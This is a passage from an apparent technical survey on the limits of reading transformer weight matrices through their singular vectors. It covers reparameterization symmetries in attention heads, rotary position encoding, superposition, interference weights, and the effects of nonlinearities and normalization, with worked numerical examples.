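This answers the objection better for the strongest vectors than for the weakest. If 64 singular values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% smaller than the one before, so the gap between neighboring values shrinks from about 0.44 at the top to about 0.03 at the bottom. Wedin's bound depends on this absolute gap. A change of size 0.03 could turn the strongest vector by at most about 4°, but the bound sets no limit for the weakest. Weak vectors can still be important, since some of them made the largest contributions to attention in Pythia.

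Millidge also said that the singular values of the MLP matrices follow a power law, so neighboring values get closer together even in relative terms. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, the 10th value is about 5% larger than the 11th, but the 100th is only 0.5% larger than the 101st. This may be one reason the MLP token lists had lost their themes by about the hundredth vector.

Wedin's bound describes the worst case, but ordinary noise changes the singular vectors much less. If E is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation s, ‖E‖ is about 64s, but the part of E that mixes any two particular terms is only about s. Researchers could measure how much the vectors change by comparing two checkpoints from late in training. If a vector rotates a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same, it is a poor candidate for a label.

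Even when a term is stable, its singular vectors u and v can both be negated without changing it. Franco and colleagues therefore count a feature pair as aligned whether both cosines are positive or both are negative. In a QK matrix, a term's contribution σ(u·r)(v·s) is positive whether both dot products are positive or both are negative, so the term can't distinguish the two cases, and the weights alone can't show which one the head relies on.

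### Rewriting the weights inside a head

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key weights only through their product. Choose any invertible matrix A, replace W_Q with AW_Q, and replace W_K with A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose. Then

(AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K) = W_QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀW_K = W_QᵀW_K.

Every score stays the same, and so does every output of the network. If the head has query and key biases, they need the same treatment as the weights, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out. A small example with A = diag(10, 1) shows what happens to the singular vectors:

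| | W_Q | W_K | W_QᵀW_K | Strongest read direction of W_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | diag(1, 1) | diag(3, 1) | diag(3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| After | diag(10, 1) | diag(0.3, 1) | diag(3, 1) | (0, 1) |

The two heads behave identically, but someone who looked only at W_K would name one direction as the most important in the first version and the other direction in the second. The head's behaviour determines only the space that W_K reads from. Within that space, other choices of A can give W_K any set of perpendicular read directions, with any strengths.

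The value and output weights have the same freedom. For any invertible B, replacing W_V with BW_V and W_O with W_OB⁻¹ leaves W_OW_V unchanged. If W_V is diag(3, 1) and W_O is the identity, then B = diag(0.1, 1) turns W_V into diag(0.3, 1) and W_O into diag(10, 1). The top right singular vector of W_V moves from the first axis to the second, while the OV matrix is still diag(3, 1).

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that these are the only small changes that preserve what an attention layer computes. They assume that the weight matrices have full rank, that no two heads have the same QK matrix, and that the layer has no biases or rotary position encoding. Their proof also shows that the layer's function determines each head's QK and OV matrices. In GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads has its own A and B, which contain 4,096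 numbers each, so about 1.2 million numbers can vary without affecting the output.

This is a strong reason to decompose the products rather than their separate factors. Millidge and Black decomposed the OV matrices, and Franco and colleagues decomposed the QK matrices, so neither result depends on A or B.

Adding biases to the product makes its singular vectors partly arbitrary again. A softmax gives the same output when the same amount is added to all its scores, and a key bias adds the same amount to the score of every visible token. Changing that bias therefore has no effect on attention, but it does change the augmented QK matrix that Ahmad and colleagues decomposed. Suppose the stream has one dimension, W_Q and W_K are both 1, and there is no query bias. With a key bias of 0, the key-side singular vector is (0, 1), where the first coordinate belongs to the constant input. Changing the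 key bias to 1 rotates this vector by 45°, to (0.71, 0.71), without changing where the head attends.

Other measurements made inside a head have the same weakness. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. The keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but rewriting the head with A = diag(10, 1) changes it to −0.98, and A = diag(0.1, 1) changes it to 0.98. KeyDiff could therefore discard different tokens in two networks with identical outputs. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they object to using such cosines to explain what a head computes. They make the same objection to Prism-Δ, a steering method whose developers compare the leading singular vectors of different heads in these internal coordinates.

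### The output matrix of all heads together

Model files usually store the output weights of all the heads in a layer side by side in one wide matrix. Taking the SVD of this matrix mixes the heads in a way that depends on each head's arbitrary B.

Suppose that a layer has two heads of width one, which write along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a head's output weights by ten and dividing its value weights by ten leaves the layer's function unchanged:

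| Head with output weights multiplied by ten | Strongest write direction of the stored matrix | Write direction of head 1's OV matrix | Write direction of head 2's OV matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Head 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Head 2 | (0.60, 0.80) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The stored matrix can thus make either head look dominant, or suggest a direction that neither head writes along. Manvi and Tajreen's directions for Gemma's attention output matrix have this problem because a block of 512 columns covers two of the model's heads. Their steering tests still measure what those directions do, but the network's function doesn't explain why the SVD returned them.

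Parameter decomposition also operates on stored matrices, but this problem affects it less. If P is one piece of W_K, then A⁻ᵀP is a piece of the rewritten matrix, and removing either piece from its matrix has the same effect on the output. A test based on removal therefore gives the same result for corresponding pieces in both versions.

MLP layers in many newer models allow a similar change, and they have no equivalent of the OV matrix to use instead. In a SwiGLU layer, each neuron's value is the product of a gate and a second number computed from separate "up" weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a neuron's up weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the same constant doesn't change the layer's output. Suppose such a layer's output matrix has columns (3, 4) and (0, 5). Making the first column ten times larger and the first neuron's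 up weights ten times smaller moves the strongest write direction from (0.32, 0.95) to (0.60, 0.80). A researcher could remove this ambiguity by scaling each column by its neuron's typical activation, but that requires data. GPT-2's activation function doesn't allow this rescaling, so the token lists from its MLP matrices don't have this problem.

### Whether training settles the matter

There is some reason to expect training to produce balanced factors, meaning that W_QW_Qᵀ and W_KW_Kᵀ are about equal. If they are exactly equal, the read directions of W_K are the key-side singular vectors of the QK matrix, and their strengths are the square roots of the QK matrix's strengths. In the earlier example, the balanced version has W_Q = W_K = diag(1.73, 1). The only change still possible without changing the QK matrix is a rotation inside the head, which doesn't affect any direction in the residual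 stream, so an SVD of the stored factors would be safe.

The argument for balance is simplest with a single query weight q and a single key weight k. The loss depends only on their product qk. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to qk, gradient descent with very small steps changes q at the rate −gk and k at the rate −gq. The difference q² − k² therefore changes at the rate −2gqk + 2gqk = 0. Nguyen and Montúfar prove the general version, in which training leaves W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ and the corresponding difference for the value and output weights constant. If the weights start small and grow a lot, these differences become small relative to the weights.

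But a constant difference also means that training preserves whatever imbalance it starts with. If q² − k² starts at h, both weights are positive, and the product reaches p, then q² ends at

(h + √(h² + 4p²)) / 2.

For p = 3, training that starts with h = 0 ends with both weights at 1.73, while training that starts with h = 8 ends with q = 3 and k = 1. Nguyen and Montúfar derive this formula and a matrix version, in which the singular values of the trained factors depend partly on the imbalance at initialization. However, weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, pushes the weights towards balance by shrinking h over time.

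Nguyen and Montúfar also tested the prediction on a small six-layer character-level language model, trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps without weight decay. As a control, they tracked the sums of the same matrices, which needn't stay constant under the theory. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys. For the value and output weights in two layers, this was true only for about the first 5,000 steps. The experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and so breaks the exact cancellation. Balance is therefore a plausible guess about a large model, and a researcher who relies on it should check the weights.

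Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one specific set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use. But they say this fact concerns the weights and the training procedure together, and that researchers should show it is stable across random seeds before they generalize from it. The geometry cannot explain the model's outputs if it can change while every output stays the same, though it may be useful for other purposes. For example, *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for internal rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, and *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) warns that a change of basis can slightly alter a model's results once the computer rounds the new weights.

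### Rotary position encoding

Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, to tell a head how far apart two tokens are. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly from one token to the next and others very slowly. For two tokens at a distance τ, the score becomes

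rᵀW_QᵀR(τ)W_K s,

where R(τ) is the rotation that corresponds to that distance.

With RoPE, a rewriting of the head must preserve the scores at every distance, which rules out most choices of A. Yao and colleagues show that, when every pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, A can only rotate each pair and scale both its coordinates by the same factor. In a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters in A from 4,096 to 64. The choice A = diag(10, 1) no longer works if its two coordinates form a pair, but A can still enlarge one pair relative to another, so the singular vectors of W_K alone remain arbitrary. RoPE does not act on values, so the value and output weights can be rewritten as freely as before.

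RoPE also means that a head no longer has a single QK matrix. It has a different one, W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, for each distance. Suppose that a head has just one pair of coordinates, with W_Q = W_K = diag(3, 1). At distance zero, the QK matrix is diag(9, 1), which has a clear strongest direction. At a distance where the pair has turned by 90°, it is

```
| 0  -3 |
| 3   0 |
```

Both singular values of this matrix are 3, so it has no strongest direction. An SVD at distance zero strictly describes only how a token attends to itself, so it can be a poor guide to how the same head attends to more distant tokens.

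Franco and colleagues tested this case by adding RoPE to their toy network. The head had five coordinate pairs, which rotated at speeds from 1 to 0.025 radians per token, and a context of 16 tokens. They trained it to respond to three feature pairs regardless of distance, and to a fourth by an amount that rose and fell with distance at the rotation speed of the second-fastest coordinate pair. After training, the singular vectors of the distance-zero QK matrix aligned with all four feature pairs. The distance-dependent features were in the second-fastest coordinate pair, and the others were in the three slowest, where rotation disturbs them least.

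This explains how singular vectors can remain informative under RoPE. If a head handles a feature in a slow pair, the relevant part of its QK matrix hardly changes over short distances. In the toy network, the slowest pair turns by only about 21° over the whole context. The researchers call the study preliminary, and the positional target was easy to represent because it was a cosine at exactly one of the speeds available to the head. A head in a language model may need a response to distance that combines several speeds. The Pythia results are somewhat reassuring, since many of the model's heads developed concentrated attention scores even though it uses RoPE.

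### Rotating the residual stream

The freedom to rotate the whole residual stream matters much less for interpreting singular vectors. If P is the rotation, every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes PW, and every matrix W that reads from it becomes WPᵀ. A head's OV matrix M becomes PMPᵀ, and its QK matrix changes in the same way. The singular values stay the same. The singular vectors in the stream rotate together with the features and the unembedding vectors, so the cosines between them and the list of tokens for each singular vector don't change.

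| | Change of basis inside a head | Rotation of the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of W_Q, W_K, W_V or one head's W_O | Can change | Stay the same |
| Stream directions from those matrices | Can change | Rotate with the stream |
| Space that those directions span | Stays the same | Rotates with the stream |
| Singular values of one head's QK or OV matrix | Stay the same | Stay the same |
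| Singular vectors of one head's QK or OV matrix | Stay the same | Rotate with the stream |

*Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) gives an algorithm that uses this freedom to rotate a transformer's weights into a standard orientation. Once the learned gains have been merged into the neighbouring weights, the rotation preserves the network's function because it preserves the length of the stream vector, on which RMSNorm depends. LayerNorm allows only rotations that leave unchanged the direction in which all coordinates are equal.

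Stretching the stream would be another matter. If S stretches some directions more than others, M becomes SMS⁻¹, and its singular values can change. With S = diag(10, 1), for example:

```
M  =  | 1  1 |        SMS⁻¹  =  | 1  10 |
      | 0  1 |                  | 0   1 |
```

The singular values change from 1.62 and 0.62 to 10.10 and 0.10. In a network without normalization, the stretched version would compute the same function if every other matrix changed to match. The function therefore would not determine the singular values of an OV matrix or which directions in the stream are at right angles. Normalization rules out such a stretch because the stretch would change the relative lengths of the stream vectors.

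## Features that overlap or outnumber the singular directions

A matrix's singular vectors may match none of the network's features, even when the network's function uniquely determines the matrix and the matrix uniquely determines its singular vectors. Superposition makes a mismatch likely for two reasons. A matrix of rank r has at most r singular terms, but far more features can pass through it. The singular directions must also be at right angles to one another, while features in superposition overlap. Overlap alone can cause a mismatch with as few as two features.

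### Two pathways with a small overlap

Suppose that a matrix responds to the input direction b₁ by writing along a₁, and to b₂ by writing along a₂:

W = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ

All four directions have length one, and s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two pathways. The read directions b₁ and b₂ are at right angles, but the write directions overlap, with a₁·a₂ = c. If c were zero, this sum would be an SVD of W.

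The read directions in an SVD are the eigenvectors of WᵀW. With b₁ and b₂ as the coordinate axes,

```
WᵀW  =  | s₁²      s₁s₂c |
        | s₁s₂c    s₂²   |
```

If both strengths are 1, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), and the read directions are (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₁ − b₂)/√2. With c = 0.5, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. Each read direction is 45° from both b₁ and b₂, so neither one identifies a single pathway. The earlier 2×2 matrix, whose SVD gave a sum and a difference of the two inputs, is the same case with strengths of 5 and c = 0.8.

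Reducing the overlap to c = 0.1 moves the singular values closer together, to 1.05 and 0.95, but the read directions are still the sum and the difference. This holds for any overlap above zero, as long as the two strengths are equal.

Unequal strengths do help. If s₁ is the larger strength and c is positive, the read directions are off by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2s₁s₂c / (s₁² − s₂²).

| Strengths | Overlap c | Singular values | Error in the read directions |
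|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 and 0.71 | 45° |
| 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 and 0.95 | 45° |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.1 | 1.12 and 0.98 | 23° |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 2.07 and 0.83 | 17° |
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 2.00 and 0.99 | 4° |

So a small overlap ruins the recovery when the strengths are close but does little harm when they are well separated. The rule about gaps between singular values applies again, with the overlap as the disturbance. In the last row, the write directions are off by about 2° for the stronger pathway and 8° for the weaker one. The weaker pathway's error is larger because its singular vector must be perpendicular to the stronger pathway's singular vector, and a₂ isn't.

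Close strengths are probably common in trained matrices. In the OV matrix that Millidge replotted, neighbouring singular values differ by about 4% on average. Two random directions in GPT-2 medium's 1,024-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.03. If two pathways' strengths were 4% apart, even an overlap that small would put the read directions off by about 19°, though training might arrange the pathways better than chance would.

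A deletion experiment like the one on "fire" could easily miss the error. With equal strengths, removing the sum term changes the output for b₁ from a₁ to (a₁ − a₂)/2, which lowers the score for "fire" if a₁ points towards that token. The difference term could also produce a misleadingly tidy list of tokens, with one pathway's at the top and the other's at the bottom. Millidge and Black often found two aspects of a topic at the two ends of a vector. A blend of two related pathways would produce this pattern, but so would a single feature that runs between opposites.

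### More directions than dimensions

In 2022, a reader of Millidge and Black's post objected that the SVD can never recover a dense packing of directions. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, which is enough to fit more than 150,000 directions with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.25. The SVD of a matrix that reads from this stream returns at most 768 directions.

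Millidge agreed that the SVD would miss most of the directions in such a packing, but gave two reasons why it might still be useful. Nobody knew how much of the available room networks use, so the SVD might find a reasonable fraction of the directions. And if a network places related features close together, a singular vector might be a useful average of them. He also said he did not necessarily expect a weight matrix to pack directions this way, even if the activations did.

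The strongest singular vector can be a useful average of several pathways. Suppose a matrix has ten pathways of strength 1, with perpendicular read directions and a cosine of 0.5 between each pair of write directions. The strongest singular value is then √5.5, about 2.35, and its write direction points along the average of the ten. That average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them, so its token list should have a clear theme. The other nine singular values are all 0.71, so the matrix does not determine their individual vectors. If each pathway were for a different kind of weather, an analyst would learn that the matrix's output relates to weather, but not that it has ten separate pathways.

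There is some evidence that networks place related features close together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on records of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. In earlier toy models, features occurred independently, so any overlap between them was noise that the network had to filter out. Real words often occur together, so if "December" and "Christmas" share part of their directions, the presence of one helps the network reconstruct the other. With 200 dimensions, the learned word directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

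Weight decay favours clusters because they need smaller weights. A network that filters out overlap needs a direction of about unit length for each feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, here 10,000, compared with 200 for a network that only projects the data onto 200 shared directions. Prieto and colleagues point out that the best purely linear autoencoder makes this kind of projection, and that its shared directions are the principal components of the data, which come from an SVD. An SVD can therefore find the space in which a group of related features lies.

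The singular value decomposition will not generally find the features within that space. In the same autoencoders, the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. If the months were evenly spaced, the two singular values would be equal, as with the pentagon. The decomposition would then find the plane that represents the time of year, but its two axes within that plane would be arbitrary.

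*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which five features share three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The singular values of the feature matrix are √2 for the axis and √1.5, twice, for the plane. The SVD therefore correctly separates the coin features from the rock-paper-scissors features. However, it has only one term for "heads" and "tails" together, and its two directions in the plane are arbitrary because their singular values are equal.

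Ivanov and colleagues prove that this pattern is typical of their toy models. When the features use all the available capacity, each one lies in a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, which is a set of directions with the same singular value, and the features in that space spread evenly across it. This helps identify which features interact, but it makes it hard to label singular vectors one by one. Even the grouping can disappear, as it did in Franco and colleagues' autoencoder without an attention head. The ten opposite pairs were about equally strong, so every direction in the space was roughly as good a singular vector as any other. The head's QK matrix did not have this problem, because it had to respond to particular pairs.

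Franco and colleagues acknowledge that something like averaging may happen in real models, and that some of a head's singular vectors could follow directions that are merely overrepresented among the features. But they say many singular vectors in language models have more specific interpretations than that. An average over ten related features would also have a specific interpretation, however.

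### Why another factorization is not enough

It might seem that a cleverer factorization could avoid the requirement of right angles. But if W = FG, then for any invertible matrix M of the right size,

W = (FM)(M⁻¹G).

In the two-pathway example, one choice of F has columns s₁a₁ and s₂a₂, another gives the singular terms, and the rest give other blends. Nothing in W favours one of them, so a method can return a single answer only by adding a rule, and the answer will match the network's features only if the features obey it. (Some simplified networks have weights that form a three-way table, which can have a unique decomposition without right angles, but an ordinary matrix does not.)

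*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) surveys methods for decomposing activations and groups them by how many features each assumes. The SVD, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) make the most sense if there are no more features than dimensions. NMF requires every entry of both factors to be nonnegative, rather than requiring directions to be at right angles. Researchers used it to summarize 640,000 activation vectors from AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, with 36 features, some of which people could recognize as chess concepts. The nonnegativity requirement suits ReLU outputs, which are never negative, but not most weight matrices, which have entries of both signs.

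When there are more features than dimensions, the methods in the survey rely on sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are present on any one input. This approach is called sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders are one example, and they are trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the dictionary.

If b₁ and b₂ enter the two-pathway matrix one at a time, in varying amounts, the outputs lie on two lines, one along a₁ and one along a₂. Plotting the outputs reveals both directions, whatever the angle between them. If both inputs are instead always present, in independent amounts that follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the outputs form a single elliptical cloud. Infinitely many other pairs of directions would produce the same cloud, so no method could find a₁ and a₂ from those outputs. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the information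 that separates the pathways comes from the inputs and their sparsity.

A sparsity penalty can also favor the wrong features. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). An activation of (1, 1) could be one unit each of the first two features, or 1.41 units of the third. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder favors the third, because it is lower for one active entry of 1.41 than for two that total 2. If the first two features often occur together, that interpretation may be wrong. Hänni and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which a sparse autoencoder recovered the true features quite well, but only with the right dictionary size and penalty. In a real model, researchers have to choose both without knowing the true features.

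Sparse coding of activations gives the directions in which a network represents things, but an analyst still has to work out which of those directions a weight matrix connects.

### Connections that serve no function

Even a perfect list of features would not make the weights between them easy to read. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, argues that when two layers hold features in superposition, the connections between those features are in superposition too. This bears directly on Millidge's guess that a weight matrix might not do any packing of its own.

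Olah, Turner and Conerly returned to the autoencoder that computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b) and treated WᵀW as a table of connections between features, which they call virtual weights. The entry for features i and j is wᵢ·wⱼ, the amount that one unit of feature j adds to the network's estimate of feature i. The network should return each feature unchanged, so the ideal table is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nonzero entries off the diagonal, which they call interference weights, exist only because the features had to overlap. These weights don't improve the network's predictions, and usually make them slightly worse.

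Such connections can make up most of the table. In the simplest version of the experiment, 100 features share 20 dimensions. If all the feature vectors have length one, the squared entries of WᵀW sum to at least 100²/20 = 500, and the diagonal contributes only 100. Interference therefore makes up at least 80% of the sum, however long the network trains.

An SVD cannot remove this interference. Denoising with an SVD usually means keeping the strongest terms and dropping the rest, which works when the signal has low rank. Here the signal is the identity matrix, which has 100 equal singular values, while WᵀW has at most 20 nonzero ones. If the features are spread evenly, dropping half of those 20 terms raises the share of interference from 80% to about 90%. The low rank of a matrix in a network may thus reflect how much the network had to compress rather than how many separate things it does.

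Most interference in the first toy model is small, which makes large entries easier to pick out. The researchers therefore built a harder case, in which a network with 128 features and only 16 dimensions has to approximate ReLU(Ax + v) for a sparse random matrix A. The useful and useless connections in this network overlap in size, so no threshold separates them. Anthropic's earlier study of a one-layer language model found the same overlap for a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

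Olah and colleagues consider two ways to tell the two kinds of connection apart. One compares each virtual weight with the corresponding weight in an uncompressed network. The other sets a virtual weight to zero and measures the change in the network's loss. Both work in a toy model, but neither scales well. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and the researchers expect large models may need billions of features. They also tried substitutes that take less computation, such as the size of a weight, its average effect across the data, and how often it has an effect. These looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the improvement in loss each one captured, instead of how many useful weights it found.

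*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives stronger evidence that removing many of these connections would improve the network. Its method learns to rank the parts of a model by how much they affect its outputs, and one test applies it to the 128-feature network. The test keeps the highest-ranked virtual weights and sets all the others to zero together, because testing one weight at a time ignores how weights interact. With the right number of weights kept, the network had a lower loss than the original. The ranking needed data and a training procedure, so this result doesn't support reading the weights alone.

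Interference matters most in a global account of a network, one that holds for all inputs. On any single input, most features are absent, and connections from absent features contribute nothing. Olah and colleagues say they developed attribution graphs, which trace the model's behaviour on one example, largely to avoid interference weights. A global account has to include every connection, even those that serve no purpose. A list of the weights' singular vectors is a global account, and an analyst cannot tell how much of a vector's strength comes from connections whose removal would improve the network.

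Useful and useless connections are harder to tell apart in real data than in these toy models. The main experiments used features that occur independently, so any overlap was noise. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improved the reconstruction, so filtering it out as interference would have been a mistake. Interference weights can affect behaviour even when they serve no purpose, and some researchers suspect they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think analysts can probably ignore interference weights when checking a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced. They ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence.

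They also question whether a network's weights are a sum of separate mechanisms. Suppose a network has to double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can represent one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number, and then double both with a single weight of 2. Adding two separate doubling mechanisms would give a weight of 4. An SVD returns one term here, and only the sign of the input shows which feature the term is doubling. Parameter decomposition also assumes that mechanisms add up, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether it separates useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

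### A head with too many features to detect

One result for attention heads is more encouraging. Franco and colleagues reduced the head's width to five in their toy network, which had 20 features in ten dimensions, so the head's QK matrix had at most five singular terms. They then trained it to respond to between five and ten pairs of features, with target scores that fell steadily from one pair to the next.

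Although there were more pairs than terms, the pairs with the highest targets each kept one of the five terms to itself, and those with the lowest targets shared the weakest singular vector. Franco and colleagues saw the same pattern with a head of width ten and up to 20 pairs. They conclude that most singular vectors still correspond to features when a head is over capacity.

Even if four of the five terms each detect one pair, with ten pairs to detect, the other six must share the last term. Most of the pairs therefore have no singular vector of their own. The head also can't tell those six pairs apart, because a term that responds to any of six features in the query and any of six in the key will respond to 36 combinations, and the researchers wanted only six of them.

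The declining targets made the SVD's task easier by giving the pairs different strengths. In the two-pathway example, different strengths kept a small overlap from doing damage. If several pairs had the same target, their singular values would probably be close, and the vectors could be arbitrary blends even if the features were perpendicular. All the runs with several pairs used unequal targets. The task was also easier because the network could move its features to suit its only head, which a language model cannot do for every head at once.

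In the toy network, the shared term was the weakest, so an analyst could distrust the terms with the smallest singular values. Doing so might not be safe in a language model, since weak terms made the largest contributions to attention in several of Pythia's heads. If the toy pattern held in those heads, the terms that contributed most to attention would also be the most likely to mix several features. Otherwise, the toy network would be a poor guide to which terms are mixed.

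Franco and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and list the behaviour of overloaded heads as an open question. The experiment also tested only mild overload, with at most twice as many pairs as the head's width. If the same pattern held, a head of width 64 that responded to 200 pairs would have 63 terms with one pair each and one term with the other 137. Nobody has shown whether the extra pairs would still collect in one term at that ratio or spread to the others.

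## Nonlinearities, normalization and the inputs a matrix receives

An SVD describes a matrix in isolation, for inputs that could point in any direction. In a network, earlier layers determine which inputs the matrix receives, normalization rescales those inputs, and a nonlinear function often alters the output before it reaches the next matrix. All three affect how much a singular term matters. With a nonlinearity, two layers can compute different things even when their matrices have the same input singular vectors and singular values.

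### A rotation before a ReLU

Compare ReLU(x) with ReLU(Rx), where R rotates two-dimensional vectors by 45°:

```
R  =  | 0.71  -0.71 |
      | 0.71   0.71 |
```

The first function uses the identity matrix in place of R. Both matrices preserve the length of every input, so all their singular values are 1, and any two perpendicular directions are a valid set of read directions for either one. The functions still differ:

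| Input | ReLU(x) | ReLU(Rx) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.71) |
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The unrotated layer gives different outputs for the last two inputs, but the rotated layer gives the same output for both, so no later layer can recover the difference.

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its output depends on each neuron's input direction, which is a row of the weight matrix W. The right singular vectors and singular values don't determine these rows, because they depend only on WᵀW. Rotating the neurons replaces W with QW, which changes the rows but leaves WᵀW the same, since QᵀQ is the identity. In a purely linear network, the next matrix could undo Q, but with a ReLU in between it generally can't, so the rotated network generally computes a different function.

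This is a problem for the hand labels in GPT-2, because Millidge and Black labelled the read directions of W_in. Rotating the neurons of a GPT-2 layer at random would leave all of their token lists unchanged, but the layer would no longer work. The missing information is in the write directions of W_in, which have no token lists.

A nonlinearity also prevents the effects of singular terms from adding up. Suppose one term contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, so ReLU returns 1. The output would be 0 without the first term and 3 without the second. Removing the terms one at a time therefore suggests effects of 1 and −2, which add up to −1, although the two terms together produced 1.

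For any single input, a ReLU layer without biases acts as one matrix, W_out D W_in, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. A researcher could take the SVD of that matrix instead. With W_in = R and W_out = Rᵀ, it is the identity when both neurons are active, so it has no preferred direction. When only the first neuron is active, the matrix has one nonzero singular value, and its input and output singular vectors both lie along that neuron's direction, (0.71, −0.71). The SVD therefore depends on which neurons are active, and the weights alone don't determine how often each combination occurs.

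### Gates

The gated MLP layers of many newer models, such as SwiGLU layers, compute

W_out (f(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors neuron by neuron. On an input with gate values g, the up-projection W_up acts as diag(g)W_up. If W_up is diag(3, 1), gate values of (1, 0.1) turn it into diag(3, 0.1), and gate values of (0.1, 1) turn it into diag(0.3, 1). Its strongest read direction is the first axis on one input and the second axis on the other. (Bilinear layers, which leave out the function f, are easier to analyze from their weights.)

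Manvi and Tajreen found that the raw up-projection and value matrices of Gemma-2-2B failed their tests, which they attribute to the model using a different map on real text (August 2026 preprint). The gates change the effect of the up-projection, and an attention head mixes the values from several positions. They therefore replaced both matrices with what they call effective maps. For the up-projection, they multiplied each neuron's row by its average gate value on Wikipedia text. For the value matrix, they used regression to fit a linear map from the layer's inputs to the mixed values. Both replacements passed the tests in all 26 layers.

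The tests were easy to pass, however. Directions from an effective map had to capture only 0.2 percentage points more of the output than random directions did. The steering test needed a rank correlation of only 0.05, and it applied only to matrices that write to the stream, from layer 6 onwards. Manvi and Tajreen, of Aquin Labs, describe the tests as pre-registered, but their program ran several block sizes and effective maps and kept the best passing result. All seven matrices passed in every layer. Because the rules were so lenient, the failure of the raw matrices is more informative than these passes, although the preprint gives no scores for the raw matrices.

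An average gate value may also fail to describe any actual input. If the two sets of gate values in the example occur equally often, averaging them gives the effective map diag(1.65, 0.55). Its strongest direction is the first axis, even though the second axis is stronger on half the inputs. The regression's weakness is that it picks up any correlation between inputs and mixed values in the text, whether or not the value weights produced it.

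### Normalization and its gains

RMSNorm scales every direction in the stream by the same factor, which depends on the length of the whole stream vector. Suppose a stream vector has a component of 3 along the direction for "fire" and 4 along a perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. If a layer then adds 12 along a third perpendicular direction, the length becomes 13. The "fire" component falls from 3/5 of the length to 3/13, so after normalization it is less than 40% of its earlier size, even though the layer wrote nothing along that direction. LayerNorm has the same effect after subtracting the mean.

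The learned gains γ are easier to handle. They multiply the coordinates of the normalized vector, so the gains and the next matrix W together act as W diag(γ). If W is diag(3, 1) and the gains are 0.2 and 2, the product is diag(0.6, 2), and the second direction is the stronger one. The SVD of W alone is also partly arbitrary. Suppose a gain is multiplied by ten and the matching column is divided by ten in every matrix that receives that normalization's output. This changes W but not the network's function. The product W diag(γ) stays the same, so researchers should fold the gains into the matrix before they take its SVD.

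Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, folded the LayerNorm gains into the weights and then removed parts of the weights that have no effect on the output. LayerNorm discards the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so they removed that direction from the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream. They also subtracted the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

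Centering the unembedding can change which direction ranks first. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1). The strongest direction is the first axis, with a singular value of 7.07, but it adds the same amount to both scores. After centering, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and only the second axis remains.

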